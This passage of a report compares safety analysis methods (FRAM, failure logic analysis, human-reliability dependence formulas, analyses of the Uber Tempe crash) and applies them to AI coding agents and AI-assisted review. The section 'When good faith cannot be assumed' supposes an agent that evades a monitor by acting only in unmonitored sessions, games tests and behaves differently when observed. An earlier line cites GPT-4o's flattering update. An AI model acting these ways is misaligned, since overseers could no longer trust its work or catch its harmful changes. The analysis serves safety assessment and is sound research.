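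The variations combine when somebody decides whether to integrate a change. The decision depends on the developer's submission, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules and the monitor's risk score. But the monitor examines a session only after it has ended, so the score may arrive after the code is already in use. The policies regulate all four foreground functions, so a change in the policies can weaken every safeguard at once.

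### Four ways the safeguards could weaken

The researchers then asked what would happen if several of these functions were merely acceptable at the same time. They identified four patterns, none of which requires anything to fail.

In *correlated control drift*, many small adjustments push in the same direction. Exceptions to the agent's permissions accumulate, someone deletes monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the review rules stay the same while the number of changes grows. Each decision is sensible, but all of them respond to the same pressures, such as productivity and fatigue from false alarms. Suppose three independent safeguards each miss 10% of faults, so 1 fault in 1,000 gets past all of them. If each loosens until it misses 20%, 8 in 1,000 get through, so doubling each safeguard's miss rate lets through eight times as many faults.

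The analysis moved policy-setting into the foreground to study this drift. Under Hollnagel's rules, it should then have modelled what policy-setting depends on, but the specification gives policy-setting only outputs. The pressures that supposedly cause the drift therefore appear in the text but not in the model. Adding them would show, for example, whether complaints about false alarms reach the people who set the alert thresholds.

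*Model swap discontinuity* occurs when the company upgrades the agent's model and the agent's behaviour changes overnight, while the monitor is still calibrated to the old model. This could happen if employees get a new model before anyone has finished testing it. OpenAI's flattering update of GPT-4o showed that the danger is real, but an analyst hardly needs FRAM to find it, because any procedure that requires retesting after an update would cover it.

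*Codebase saturation* demonstrates the method better because it depends on a loop. The agent writes code, the developer submits it, the reviewers integrate it, and the agent reads the result as context for its next task. Over several months, more and more of the tests and documentation reflect the agent's judgements. For example, if the agent wrongly considers a security check redundant, it may leave the check out of both the code and the tests that should have revealed the omission, so later code with the same omission passes.

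In *rationale-anchored review*, the reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, and ends up confirming that the code does what the agent intended instead of asking whether it is safe. The pharmacist did much the same after reading "standard dose for 44 kg". More time would not necessarily help, because even a careful reviewer can be anchored by the explanation. A company could test a simple remedy by hiding the explanation until the reviewer has written down what the code does.

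The researchers discarded two other patterns. In one, the agent leaked data through the side effects of its work, which was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. In the other, the monitoring and control software gradually deteriorated, which turned out to be a matter of ordinary software quality management. Rejecting these makes the remaining four more credible, though the list may still be incomplete. A language model suggested candidate patterns and helped identify the couplings, and the researchers warn that this may have skewed what they considered.

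### A model built without watching the work

FRAM is meant for work-as-done, and Hollnagel says the best source of information about it is the people who do the work. An interviewer might ask them which undesirable conditions they have had to get used to. Carlucci and colleagues observed no work and relied on public documents, so they modelled work-as-imagined. They acknowledge this and do not claim that any of the four patterns is occurring at a particular company.

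*Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* describes a more typical approach. To design a robotic assistant for treating wounds after surgery, researchers built a FRAM model from 28 observations of the treatment and checked it against the literature. Observing software developers in the same way could show how often they approve an agent's commands without reading them, information that no safety policy contains.

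Companies could also measure some of the drift. Carlucci and colleagues propose tracking the number and age of permission exceptions, the delay between an alert and an intervention, and how much code agents write relative to how much reviewers can handle. Companies would publish only summaries and give the full figures to an auditor in confidence, because the details could help an attacker. A rising number of old exceptions would be much better evidence of drift than the model.

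### Attempts to add numbers and proofs

Hollnagel's guide offers no calculation, because there is no generally accepted way to express variability as a number. Many researchers have tried to supply one. Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, in *Framing the FRAM* (2020), reviewed these attempts along with the rest of the research on the method. (Hollnagel is one of the reviewers, and all of them work with FRAM.)

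Analysts often use simulation. They score each possible variation, assign it a probability and have a computer draw thousands of random combinations to find which couplings most often become critical. Researchers have used this method to find critical paths through air traffic controllers' work in a runway incursion, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be.

Such a simulation needs to represent why variations coincide. If hurried doctors write ambiguous prescriptions when the pharmacist is also rushed, a program that samples the two variations independently will miss the resonance it is meant to find.

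A Bayesian network can represent this kind of dependence, and researchers have combined Bayesian networks with FRAM to estimate human error probabilities. These networks cannot contain loops, so an analyst could include codebase saturation only by splitting it into time periods, with one month's code affecting the next month's.

Bellini, Ceravolo and Nesi (2017) measured damping instead. Their *variability rate* is the amount of variation from one function that the next can absorb without becoming much more variable. Where data were lacking, they used fuzzy logic to turn experts' judgements into numbers. They applied the method to a city's transport system in a flash flood and found that it could absorb considerably more variation if sensors and residents were connected. The figures help to compare the system with and without these connections, but they depend on the experts' judgement and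 are not a forecast. A rate for human reviewers would be easier to test, since a company could plant faults and vary the workload.

Other researchers have sought proof instead of estimates. In *model checking*, a program searches the possible states of a model for any that violate a safety requirement. One team applied it to a system that warns air traffic controllers when an aircraft is too low. They found that small variations, such as those in radar data and in how controllers confirmed an alert, could together have large effects. This supports Hollnagel's idea that small variations can add up, at least within a model. But the search takes so much computing that it has worked only for small models.

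Oda and colleagues used FRAM to write a formal specification, an exact description of what software must do. They began with a diagram of how a conference reviews academic papers, then specified a system in which reviewers bid for the papers they want. While writing the specification, they found activities missing from the diagram, such as viewing one's own bids, and added them. The exercise made both the diagram and the specification more complete but did not measure any risk.

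### When good faith cannot be assumed

Leveson rejects the philosophy behind FRAM and calls Safety-II "a giant step backward", particularly if it diverts resources from more successful methods. A narrower objection matters more for AI agents, namely that Hollnagel assumes that whoever performs a function intends an acceptable outcome and that harmful combinations are unintended. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption would fail if an agent deliberately adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring.

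The assumption is reasonable for most honest mistakes, and all four patterns can occur without bad intent. The assumption matters when the agent's behaviour depends on the safeguard. Suppose a monitor covers 95% of sessions. If harmful changes occur at random, about 5% of them will occur in unmonitored sessions. An agent that could tell which sessions were unmonitored might make all its harmful changes there, and the monitor would detect none of them.

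Even an agent that is not plotting against its owner may learn to pass tests without doing the job. Its errors will then also be concentrated where the tests are weak, and an analyst who treats them as ordinary variation will underestimate how many get through. Watching normal work is also less informative if the agent behaves differently when it detects an observer. STPA is better suited to such cases, because its analysts assume a worst-case environment and ask whether an action would be hazardous, whatever the controller intended.

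## Modelling interaction as the spread of failures

STPA and FRAM both leave the analyst to work out how a problem in one part of a system affects the others. *Failure logic analysis* automates much of this. For each component, the analyst writes rules that relate the failures it receives to the failures it passes on. A program combines these rules to find which failures can reach the end of the chain of components.

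Engineers first used the technique for hardware and software. *Towards Safety Risk Assessment of Socio-technical Systems via Failure Logic Analysis* (2014) extended it to humans and organizations, with an example from the petroleum industry. Montecchi and Gallina's *SafeConcert* then described a modelling language of the same name in which people, organizations, machines and programs are all components. Each component has *ports* through which failures enter and leave. Connections such as a network cable or a conversation have ports too, because they can also fail.

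A human component contains units for sensing, such as attention and perception, and units for acting, such as communication and time management. An organization has six units, including oversight, resources and rules. Both lists come from an existing scheme for classifying failures in accident investigations. The language has no special units for AI, so an AI system would be an ordinary software component.

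### Failure modes and rules

Concerto-FLA is a technique for analysing such models. *A Framework for Risk Assessment in Augmented Reality-Equipped Socio-Technical Systems* (Sheikh Bahaei, 2020) describes it with six *failure modes*, the forms a failure can take at a component's output. The examples below come from the invented hospital pharmacy.

| Failure mode | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
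| Omission | No output | The agent never has an order filled |
| Commission | Output when nobody expects it | The agent has a cancelled order filled |
| Early | Output too soon | A repeat prescription arrives a week before it is due |
| Late | Output too late | An urgent antibiotic arrives after two hours |
| Coarse value error | Wrong, and the user can detect it | A dose a thousand times too high |
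| Subtle value error | Wrong, and the user cannot detect it | A plausible dose based on the wrong weight |

A rule has an input on the left and an output on the right, such as "order late → delivery late". A component can behave in four ways, depending on its rules. It is a *source* if it produces a failure from normal input, and a *sink* if it receives a failure and corrects it. It is *propagational* if it passes on the same failure, and *transformational* if it turns one failure mode into another. The same component can do all four. A pharmacist might stop every coarse error, pass on most subtle ones and occasionally add a mistake.

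### A dose limit that changes too late

Suppose a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a drug, and the hospital takes three months to update the limit in its software. An AI classifier compares each order with the limit and labels it "safe" or "check". A pharmacist sees the label and decides whether to release the order. The analyst might write these rules:

| Component | Rule | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
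| Hospital | notice normal → limit late | Source |
| Classifier | limit normal → label normal | Passes on normal input |
| Classifier | limit late → label subtly wrong | Transformational |
| Pharmacist | label normal → release normal | Passes on normal input |
| Pharmacist who relies on the label | label subtly wrong → release subtly wrong | Propagational |
| Pharmacist who checks the current guideline | label subtly wrong → release normal | Sink |

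The program keeps a set of possible states for each connection, and every set starts with only "normal". In each pass, the program compares the sets with the left-hand sides of the rules and adds the right-hand side of each matching rule to the next connection's set. It stops when it reaches a *fixed point*, meaning that a pass adds nothing new.

| Pass | Limit | Label | Release, if the pharmacist relies on the label | Release, if the pharmacist checks |
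|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | normal | normal | normal | normal |
| 1 | normal, late | normal | normal | normal |
| 2 | normal, late | normal, subtle | normal | normal |
| 3 | normal, late | normal, subtle | normal, subtle | normal |
| 4 | no change | no change | no change | no change |

An overdose can therefore reach the ward if the pharmacist relies on the label, but not by this route if the pharmacist checks the guideline. "Normal" stays in every set because the program never removes an entry, so the sets show what is possible, not how likely it is. The calculation always ends because a set can hold at most seven entries (the six failure modes and "normal"). It would end even if the model had a loop, for example if the hospital retrained the classifier on the pharmacist's past decisions.

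The analyst can then trace the result backward, from the wrong release to the wrong label to the late limit. This is useful because the failure changes form as it spreads. Comparing two dates shows that the hospital's update is late, but the classifier's labels all arrive on time, even when they are wrong. Sheikh Bahaei's own, similar example is a car that projects information onto a transparent display in front of the driver. Late sensor data reach the driver's decision as a subtle value error, which leads to a coarse error in the driver's response.

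A chain of three components can easily be analysed without a program, and the answer depends entirely on which rule the analyst wrote for the pharmacist. If a subtle error is defined as one that no user could detect, the pharmacist could never be a sink. A pharmacist who checks can detect the error, but only with a second source of information. Whether an error is subtle therefore depends on who receives it and what other information that person can see.

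A more serious weakness is that analysts write the rules by studying each component in isolation, and the rules stay the same over time. This is reasonable for a valve but much less so for a human reviewer, because reviewers seem to become less vigilant after the AI has been right for a while. SafeConcert lets components move between normal, degraded and erroneous states, so an analyst could give the pharmacist an "alert" and a "complacent" state. But Montecchi and Gallina use those states for a separate quantitative analysis, and the failure rules assume each component has only one state.

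The evaluation of SafeConcert mostly measured what users thought of it. Industrial partners applied it to a gas detection system and to remote care, and liked its modelling features. In a questionnaire for nine outside safety experts, 80% of the responses about modelling were positive. Almost half of the responses about the analyses were blank or neutral, which the researchers think may reflect the experts' lack of first-hand experience.

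### A robot and a diesel engine

Sheikh Bahaei and Gallina's *Assessing Risk of AR and Organizational Changes Factors in Socio-technical Robotic Manufacturing* contains the largest worked example that includes all three kinds of component. It uses FRAAR, an extended framework that adds units for augmented reality (AR) and for organizational changes such as digitalization. In the example, a worker and a robot assemble part of a diesel engine. The robot brings a 4.3 kg shaft and supplies the force, while the worker positions the shaft. A projector shows instructions and the danger zone on the table around them.

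The model has nine units for the worker and ten for the company. Sheikh Bahaei and Gallina traced three scenarios through it.

- Financial pressure leads the company to demand faster work, and the time pressure affects the worker's mental state. Poor communication adds a misunderstanding. The worker makes a wrong decision and puts a hand under the shaft.
- The projector works correctly, but the table has a pattern on it, so the worker misreads the projected information and makes the same movement.
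- A fault in the robot's control software causes the gripper to drop the shaft.

In the first two scenarios, the error remains subtle until the worker acts on it, then becomes coarse because a wrong movement is visible. Seeing the error is of limited use if the shaft is already coming down. The method's main attraction is that an analyst can follow one chain from a financial strategy to a crushed hand, as in the first scenario. SoTeRiA also connects management decisions to accidents, but it needs probabilities to do so.

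Sheikh Bahaei and Gallina report that FRAAR covers 28 of 29 typical failures in human-robot interaction, all except violations of social norms. This is a weak test, because a failure counts as covered if the framework has some element to represent it. Hardware failures, for example, are covered because FRAAR has a hardware component. They also listed 41 possible sources of risk, 16 of which involved AR or organizational change. This shows that the extra units lengthen the list, but not that the added risks are real or important.

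The first author assumed the scenarios and much of the components' behaviour, and the second author reviewed those assumptions. Nobody compared the results with accidents at a factory. Some of the resulting safety requirements are too vague to act on, such as "Evaluation for communicating competence shall be provided". The researchers left quantitative analysis, a systematic way to generate scenarios, and automation of the extended method for later work.

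### Ships that need a human to take over

Failure rules are only as good as the analyst's list of what each component does for the others. H-SIA (Human-System Interaction in Autonomy) is a more systematic way to draw up that list. *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (2019) introduced it to analyse collisions involving autonomous ships, which operators may supervise from a control centre on shore.

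The analyst starts with an *event sequence diagram*, which shows what can happen after an initiating event and in what order. A flowchart of questions about the ship's design helps the analyst decide which events to include. The analyst then does a *concurrent task analysis* to work out what the ship and the operator must each do for the events to go well. The analyst breaks each task down until it involves only collecting information, making a decision or taking an action (Ramos and Thieme, 2019, in *Proceedings of the 1st International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*). These three phases come from a model of nuclear plant operators that the method also applies to the ship.

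The analyst marks *interface tasks*, where the ship or the operator needs something from the other, and *parallel tasks*, such as monitoring, which continue throughout. *A generic approach to analysing failures in human–system interaction in autonomy* (2020) then added fault trees that cover the ship and its operators together. An analyst can use a joint tree to see how a missing message from the ship leads to a missed decision on shore. A conventional analysis might instead have one tree for equipment and a separate study of human error.

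*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) applies H-SIA to a small passenger ferry that crosses a canal in Trondheim, Norway. The ferry can avoid one boat by itself, but an operator has to take over if two boats are on a collision course with it. The operator must notice the danger, press a button to take control, and steer clear. Several of these tasks depend on the ferry, which has to send the operator a picture of the traffic, and possibly an alarm, and then respond to the joystick.

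The researchers tested this in a simulator with 32 people, half of them licensed navigators and half regular computer game players. The simulated ferry slowed to a stop to let the first boat pass, as designed, but this put it in the path of the second. Participants had either 20 or 60 seconds to take over. Only some got a warning, and they supervised either one ferry in light traffic or three in heavy traffic.

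Available time had the largest effect on whether people took over successfully, followed by the complexity of the task and the warning. Experience made no significant difference. Under the more complex conditions, the estimated probability of a failed takeover was 0.31, based on a model built from the data. This figure is useful because it measures how people perform once the automation is already in trouble. A full accident estimate would also need to include how often a real ferry would meet two boats at once, which this figure does not measure.

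Others have adapted parts of the method. *Human-System Concurrent Task Analysis* (2020) uses the task analysis to develop operating procedures for underwater vehicles that inspect subsea installations. According to the UCLA Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences' *Concurrent Task Analysis for Autonomous Systems Safety*, extensions to autonomous driving are under way. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, the analyst starts with a similar map of tasks, applies failure modes to each point where a person and an autonomous system interact, then traces causes upstream and effects downstream.

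Ramos and Thieme acknowledge that two analysts may break down the same tasks differently or identify different parallel tasks. They regard this partly as useful flexibility, but it is more of a problem for anyone who wants to compare two ship designs.

### How much protection a reviewer adds

Suppose an AI system gets 2% of cases wrong and a reviewer misses 5% of errors. If the two failures are independent, a wrong result gets through in 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 cases. But the cases the AI gets wrong may also be hard for the reviewer, and the AI's explanation may make its error more convincing. Identical copies of a model have a similar problem because they share the same weaknesses.

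Analysts who use THERP or SPAR-H adjust for such *dependence* by choosing one of five levels, each with its own formula. In the table, *k* is the second task's basic error probability, here the reviewer's 0.05.

| Dependence | Probability that the second task fails if the first has failed | Reviewer misses the AI's error | Error gets through | Per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.05 | 0.001 | 10 |
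| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.0975 | 0.00195 | about 20 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.186 | 0.0037 | 37 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.525 | 0.0105 | 105 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 200 |

The result is therefore about ten times worse under high dependence than under independence. Swain devised these formulas for successive human tasks in nuclear plants, so applying them to an AI and its reviewer is only an illustration. But the order of magnitude is plausible. If a reviewer missed 61% of the AI's errors, as programmers did with silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 122 wrong results in 10,000 would get through.

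The level of dependence also affects which remedy helps most. Suppose training cuts the reviewer's basic miss rate from 5% to 1%. The number of errors that get through falls from 10 to 2 in 10,000 under independence, but only from 105 to 101 under high dependence. Reducing the dependence from high to low, without any training, would cut the 105 errors to about 20. A company might do this by having the reviewer judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, or by giving the reviewer a separate source of information.

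### Choosing a level of dependence

In SPAR-H, the analyst chooses the level of dependence between two tasks by asking whether the same crew does both, whether the tasks are close in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether the crew gets any new cues in between. These questions fit an AI and its reviewer badly, because the two are not the same crew in any ordinary sense and "the same place" means little for software.

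Whaley, Boring and colleagues (2007), in *Lessons Learned from Dependency Usage in HERA*, warn against applying the four criteria mechanically, even to people. Analysts who assign dependence without first finding a good reason why one error would make the next more likely will overestimate the chance of error. One such reason is a shared mindset, which can link different crews even years apart. Whaley and colleagues also point out that a second checker who thinks as the operator does is not truly independent. The same may be true of a reviewer who has just read the AI's explanation.

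They do not count two errors as dependent merely because the same condition, such as poor working practices, contributed to both. This is sensible when an investigator wants to know whether one error led to another, but it can mislead someone calculating a joint probability. A shared condition can make failures coincide even if neither causes the other, as understaffing did in the earlier example of two reviewers.

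The NRC's newer dependence model, part of IDHEAS, handles this better. The analyst identifies how the first failure changes the conditions for the next task, then recalculates the probability of an error on that task under the new conditions. For an AI reviewer, the analyst would work out how a wrong label affects the pharmacist's attention and information, instead of choosing between "moderate" and "high" dependence.

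### What a real estimate would need

Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the THERP handbook gave no documented basis for the percentages in its formulas and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have nevertheless used them unchanged for over 40 years.

Yang and Park showed that all five formulas are versions of one:

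P(second fails, given first failed) = a + (1 − a)k

Here *a* is the degree of dependence, which is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1 at the five levels. If the first task fails in *w* trials and both tasks fail in *m* of those, one can solve for *a*:

a = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k))

Yang and Park tried this on student operators who were starting up a simulated reactor. In one pair of tasks, students failed the first task in 2 of 15 trials and failed both tasks in 1 of those 2. With k = 0.001, taken from SPAR-H, *a* comes to about 50%, which matches THERP's high dependence. But if the student who failed both tasks had done the second correctly, the estimate would have been zero, and if the other student who failed the first task had also failed the second, it would have been 100%. Across the eight pairs they list, the estimates range from 20% to 100%, and every pair has only one or two joint failures. They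 call the analysis preliminary and are adding more data.

An estimate for an AI and its reviewer would need at least the following:

- a sample of real cases in which someone has established the right answer without relying on either the AI or the reviewer
- a record, for each case, of whether the AI was wrong *and* whether the reviewer caught it
- the conditions of the review, such as workload, difficulty and what the reviewer could see
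- the version of the AI.

The sample also has to be large. In 1,000 audited cases, an AI with a 2% error rate makes about 20 errors. The reviewer would miss about 1 of them under independence and 10 or 11 under high dependence, so 1,000 cases would probably be enough to distinguish independence from high dependence. Distinguishing independence from low dependence would require roughly 200 AI errors, and so about 10,000 cases.

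Planting faults is quicker, but the faults have to resemble the ones the AI makes. A reviewer who catches 95% of random typing errors may catch a much smaller share of plausible doses based on the wrong weight. A hospital could collect the AI's errors from audits and insert them into other pharmacists' work, provided that it stopped any wrong order from reaching a patient.

### Do the numbers give false precision?

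A figure like 0.0105 can be mistaken for a measurement when it is a guess multiplied by an estimate, and a manager may copy it into a safety report without the assumptions. Sheikh Bahaei notes that there is often too little experience with new technologies to calculate likelihoods, which is a reason to use failure rules without adding probabilities.

But leaving out the dependence does not avoid the guess. Anyone who multiplies 0.02 by 0.05 has assumed that the dependence is exactly zero, which is probably the least plausible value when the reviewer works from the AI's own output. Anyone who counts human review as a safeguard without a number has also assumed that it catches a useful share of errors. The more honest approach is to report the whole range, here from 10 to 200 wrong results in 10,000. (Even 200 is not a strict upper limit, because a reviewer can also overrule the AI when it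 is right.)

A hospital can then use the range to decide what to measure. If it will accept at most 50 wrong results in 10,000, the system passes under moderate dependence and fails under high dependence. With an AI error rate of 2%, the reviewing pharmacists can miss at most a quarter of the AI's errors. The hospital can test their miss rate without assuming a level of dependence. If they miss 11 of 20 real AI errors, the review is not good enough. If they miss 4, the hospital needs a larger test, because 20 errors are too few to show that the true miss rate is below a quarter.

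## One crash analysed with eight methods, and whether analysts agree

Safety analysis methods are hard to test because nobody has a complete list of an accident's true causes to compare the results with. Researchers can still apply several methods to one accident, or give several analysts the same method, and see how much the results differ. They have done both with a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a person, an AI system and a company all played a part.

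On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. She died at the scene. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the SUV, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph.

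| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
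| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the SUV's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings, although its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and operators often encountered such pedestrians.

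The one-second delay was also deliberate, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the software waited a second for the danger to pass or the operator to take over, but did not alert the operator. If it was then too late to avoid the collision, the software would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

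The SUV was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road. By a rough calculation, full braking at that point would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Even if the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to act, the SUV would have hit her at about 20 mph instead of 39.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the SUV was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data show that she had not. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time.

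She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people watch a system less closely because it rarely fails.

### What Uber had decided

Until about five months before the crash, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then introduced a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The second person could also have noticed a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road.

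Uber also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's driving system was in control. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, Volvo's automatic braking avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, engineers from the two companies solved both problems and left Volvo's system on.

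Uber banned operators from using their phones and had a camera pointed at each one, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. They did catch 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's video before the crash. The division that ran the tests had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

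The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed three failings at Uber as contributing factors: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against complacency. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's transportation department did too little to oversee testing.

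The driving system's mistakes are not on this list. The NTSB discusses them at length, but as a risk that Uber should have managed.

### AcciMap, the Actor Map and CAST

Stanton and colleagues analysed the crash with eight methods before the final report came out. They wanted to recommend a method for investigating serious road collisions in Britain, and they chose AcciMap, the diagram based on Rasmussen's levels.

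The analyst begins with an *Actor Map*, a chart of everyone and everything that may have influenced the accident, arranged by level. Stanton and colleagues added levels for national committees and international bodies above Rasmussen's six. Their map has 19 actors, from the International Organization for Standardization to the bicycle. The analyst then asks what each actor did, or failed to do, that contributed to the accident, writes the answers in boxes on the AcciMap, and draws arrows to show which influenced which.

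The AcciMap of the Tempe crash has 39 decisions, actions and events. One chain begins in California, where regulators revoked the registrations of Uber's test vehicles in a dispute over permits. Arizona's governor then encouraged Uber to test there instead. Stanton and colleagues drew up 21 recommendations from the AcciMap, which range from international standards for testing to putting phones in the glovebox. (Four of the 21 are really two, each listed at both the national and the international level.)

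In CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), STPA's companion method, the analyst draws the control structure and looks for three kinds of flaw: a controller did not enforce a safety constraint, something prevented an instruction from taking effect, or feedback was poor or missing. The analyst then examines why the most important controllers acted as they did.

Stanton and colleagues found flaws at every level, mostly in control rather than feedback. The final report suggests that feedback deserved more attention. Uber had a rule against phones and a camera that could have shown whether operators followed it, but its managers seldom checked the footage.

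### Where each method puts the driving system

The eight analyses treat the driving system quite differently.

| Method | What the analyst draws | Where the driving system appears |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap and Actor Map | Actors and events on levels | An actor on the lowest level, with the road and the bicycle |
| Bow-Tie | Threats leading to a hazardous event, and consequences leading from it | A recovery measure that should have prevented the collision |
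| EAST | Networks of tasks, information and social contacts | A member of the social network, like the driver and the pedestrian |
| Fault tree | Combinations of causes | Causes, such as the lack of a warning |
| FRAM | Functions and their couplings | Functions, such as classifying the pedestrian |
| HFACS | Failures sorted into categories | Part of the technological environment, a precondition for unsafe acts |
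| STAMP-CAST | A control structure | Part of the operating process, at the lowest level |
| STEP | A timeline of each actor's actions | A series of events |

EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork) comes closest to treating the driving system as a performer. Stanton and colleagues marked the people, things and tasks that performed badly as "broken nodes", including 5 of the 19 members of the social network. The Bow-Tie is the strangest of the eight because its hazardous event is "failure to detect pedestrian", yet one of the measures for recovering from this is Uber's object detection system.

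These choices can affect the remedy. An investigator who records only that the system misclassified a pedestrian will probably ask for better object recognition. Under STAMP, the driving system can also be a controller, because it operates the brakes and steering. An analyst would then ask what its process model was and why it was wrong. The software predicted that the object was standing still or moving along the next lane, partly because it had discarded the object's history when the classification changed. The remedy is to keep that history, as Uber later did. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software with this and other changes began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

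### How much the comparison shows

Stanton and colleagues compared the methods on four sets of criteria. Only AcciMap and STAMP-CAST covered all six of Rasmussen's levels. AcciMap also covered six of his seven principles of accident causation, missing only the gradual shift from safe to unsafe operation. Most of the other methods covered five principles, but Bow-Tie covered four and FRAM three. AcciMap and fault trees did best on methodological criteria, such as evidence of reliability, and AcciMap did best on practical ones, such as ease of use.

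AcciMap had an advantage on the first two sets of criteria because they come from the theory behind it. Stanton and colleagues admit that its score on the seven principles is no surprise. FRAM would probably have done better on criteria drawn from Hollnagel's work, such as how well a method represents ordinary variation. The researchers also judged the methods on the practical criteria from their own experience of using them. In their favour, they did not recommend EAST, even though Stanton helped to develop it.

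Their facts came from a short preliminary NTSB report and news stories. The final report contradicts several of them.

| Stanton and colleagues | Final NTSB report |
|---|---|
| The road had no lighting | Five of the six street lights near the crash were working |
| Herzberg died in hospital | She died at the scene |
| The system identified the pedestrian at the third attempt | It never classified her as a pedestrian |
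| Uber disabled Volvo's braking because false alarms would make the ride erratic | Uber disabled it because of radar interference and conflicting brake commands |
| The system called for emergency braking, but Uber had disabled the brakes that should have responded | Uber's own software held back hard braking |

The mistake about lighting led directly to a recommendation to improve the lighting. The last two rows matter more. Stanton and colleagues seem to have merged two separate decisions, the one-second delay in Uber's software and the switching off of Volvo's system. The worry about false alarms explains only the delay. Their recommendation to leave Volvo's system on was good, but none of their recommendations would have removed the delay.

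The AcciMap also leaves out the unwatched camera footage and the lack of a safety manager. A method can prompt an investigator to ask about supervision, but it can't provide the answer. The diagram doesn't show when a box is based on a false news story.

The analysis still identified several causes that the NTSB later confirmed, including the lone operator and Arizona's weak oversight. It also gave more weight than the NTSB did to the design of the road. The central strip had a brick path that looked like a place to cross. The NTSB describes this path but does not count it as a contributing factor. The city replaced the path with rocks after the crash.

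### One defendant

Prosecutors charged only the operator. In 2019 a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The prosecution is consistent with the NTSB's probable cause, but covers only a small part of the NTSB's explanation of the crash. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and it addressed all six recommendations to organizations: two each to the federal road safety agency and Arizona, and one each to Uber and an association of state vehicle authorities. A perfectly attentive replacement operator would still have worked alone, in a car with Volvo's emergency braking switched off.

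Ko's criticism that the charge fell on the most visible person is only partly fair. The operator controlled whether she watched television, and she broke a rule that Uber had taught her. But other people decided to remove the second person and did not watch the video, so holding people accountable for what they control would include them too. A similar failure led to the conviction of the Port of Auckland's former chief executive, but he had a specific legal duty as an officer of the company, so the two outcomes do not show that one country's prosecutors took a more systemic view.

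An AcciMap gives little help in dividing responsibility. The phone and the absence of an international standard each get a box, but the diagram doesn't show which made more difference. An investigator could compare them by asking how likely the crash would have been without each one. The simulations answer this at least partly for Volvo's braking system, but any answer for the missing standard would be largely guesswork.

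### Whether two analysts draw the same diagram

If two competent analysts reach different results from the same facts, the recommendations depend partly on whom the organization hired. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) measured how consistent analysts' results were for the Tempe crash. Thirty people who worked in safety or human factors first trained in AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and AcciNet, a newer method in which the analyst attaches causes to a network of tasks, and practised on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster. They then analysed the Tempe crash with these methods and repeated the analysis four weeks later.

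The researchers gave the participants a list of causes, so they did not have to find any themselves. With AcciMap, the participants placed 37 causes on the levels and drew links between them. With the other two methods, they assigned causes to parts of a ready-made model and then classified them.

The main measure of agreement was the *hit rate*, the share of one analyst's choices that another analyst also made. If one analyst draws 40 links and another draws 10 of them, the hit rate is 0.25. The researchers considered a rate above 0.80 acceptable. They used ten of the more experienced participants to compare different analysts.

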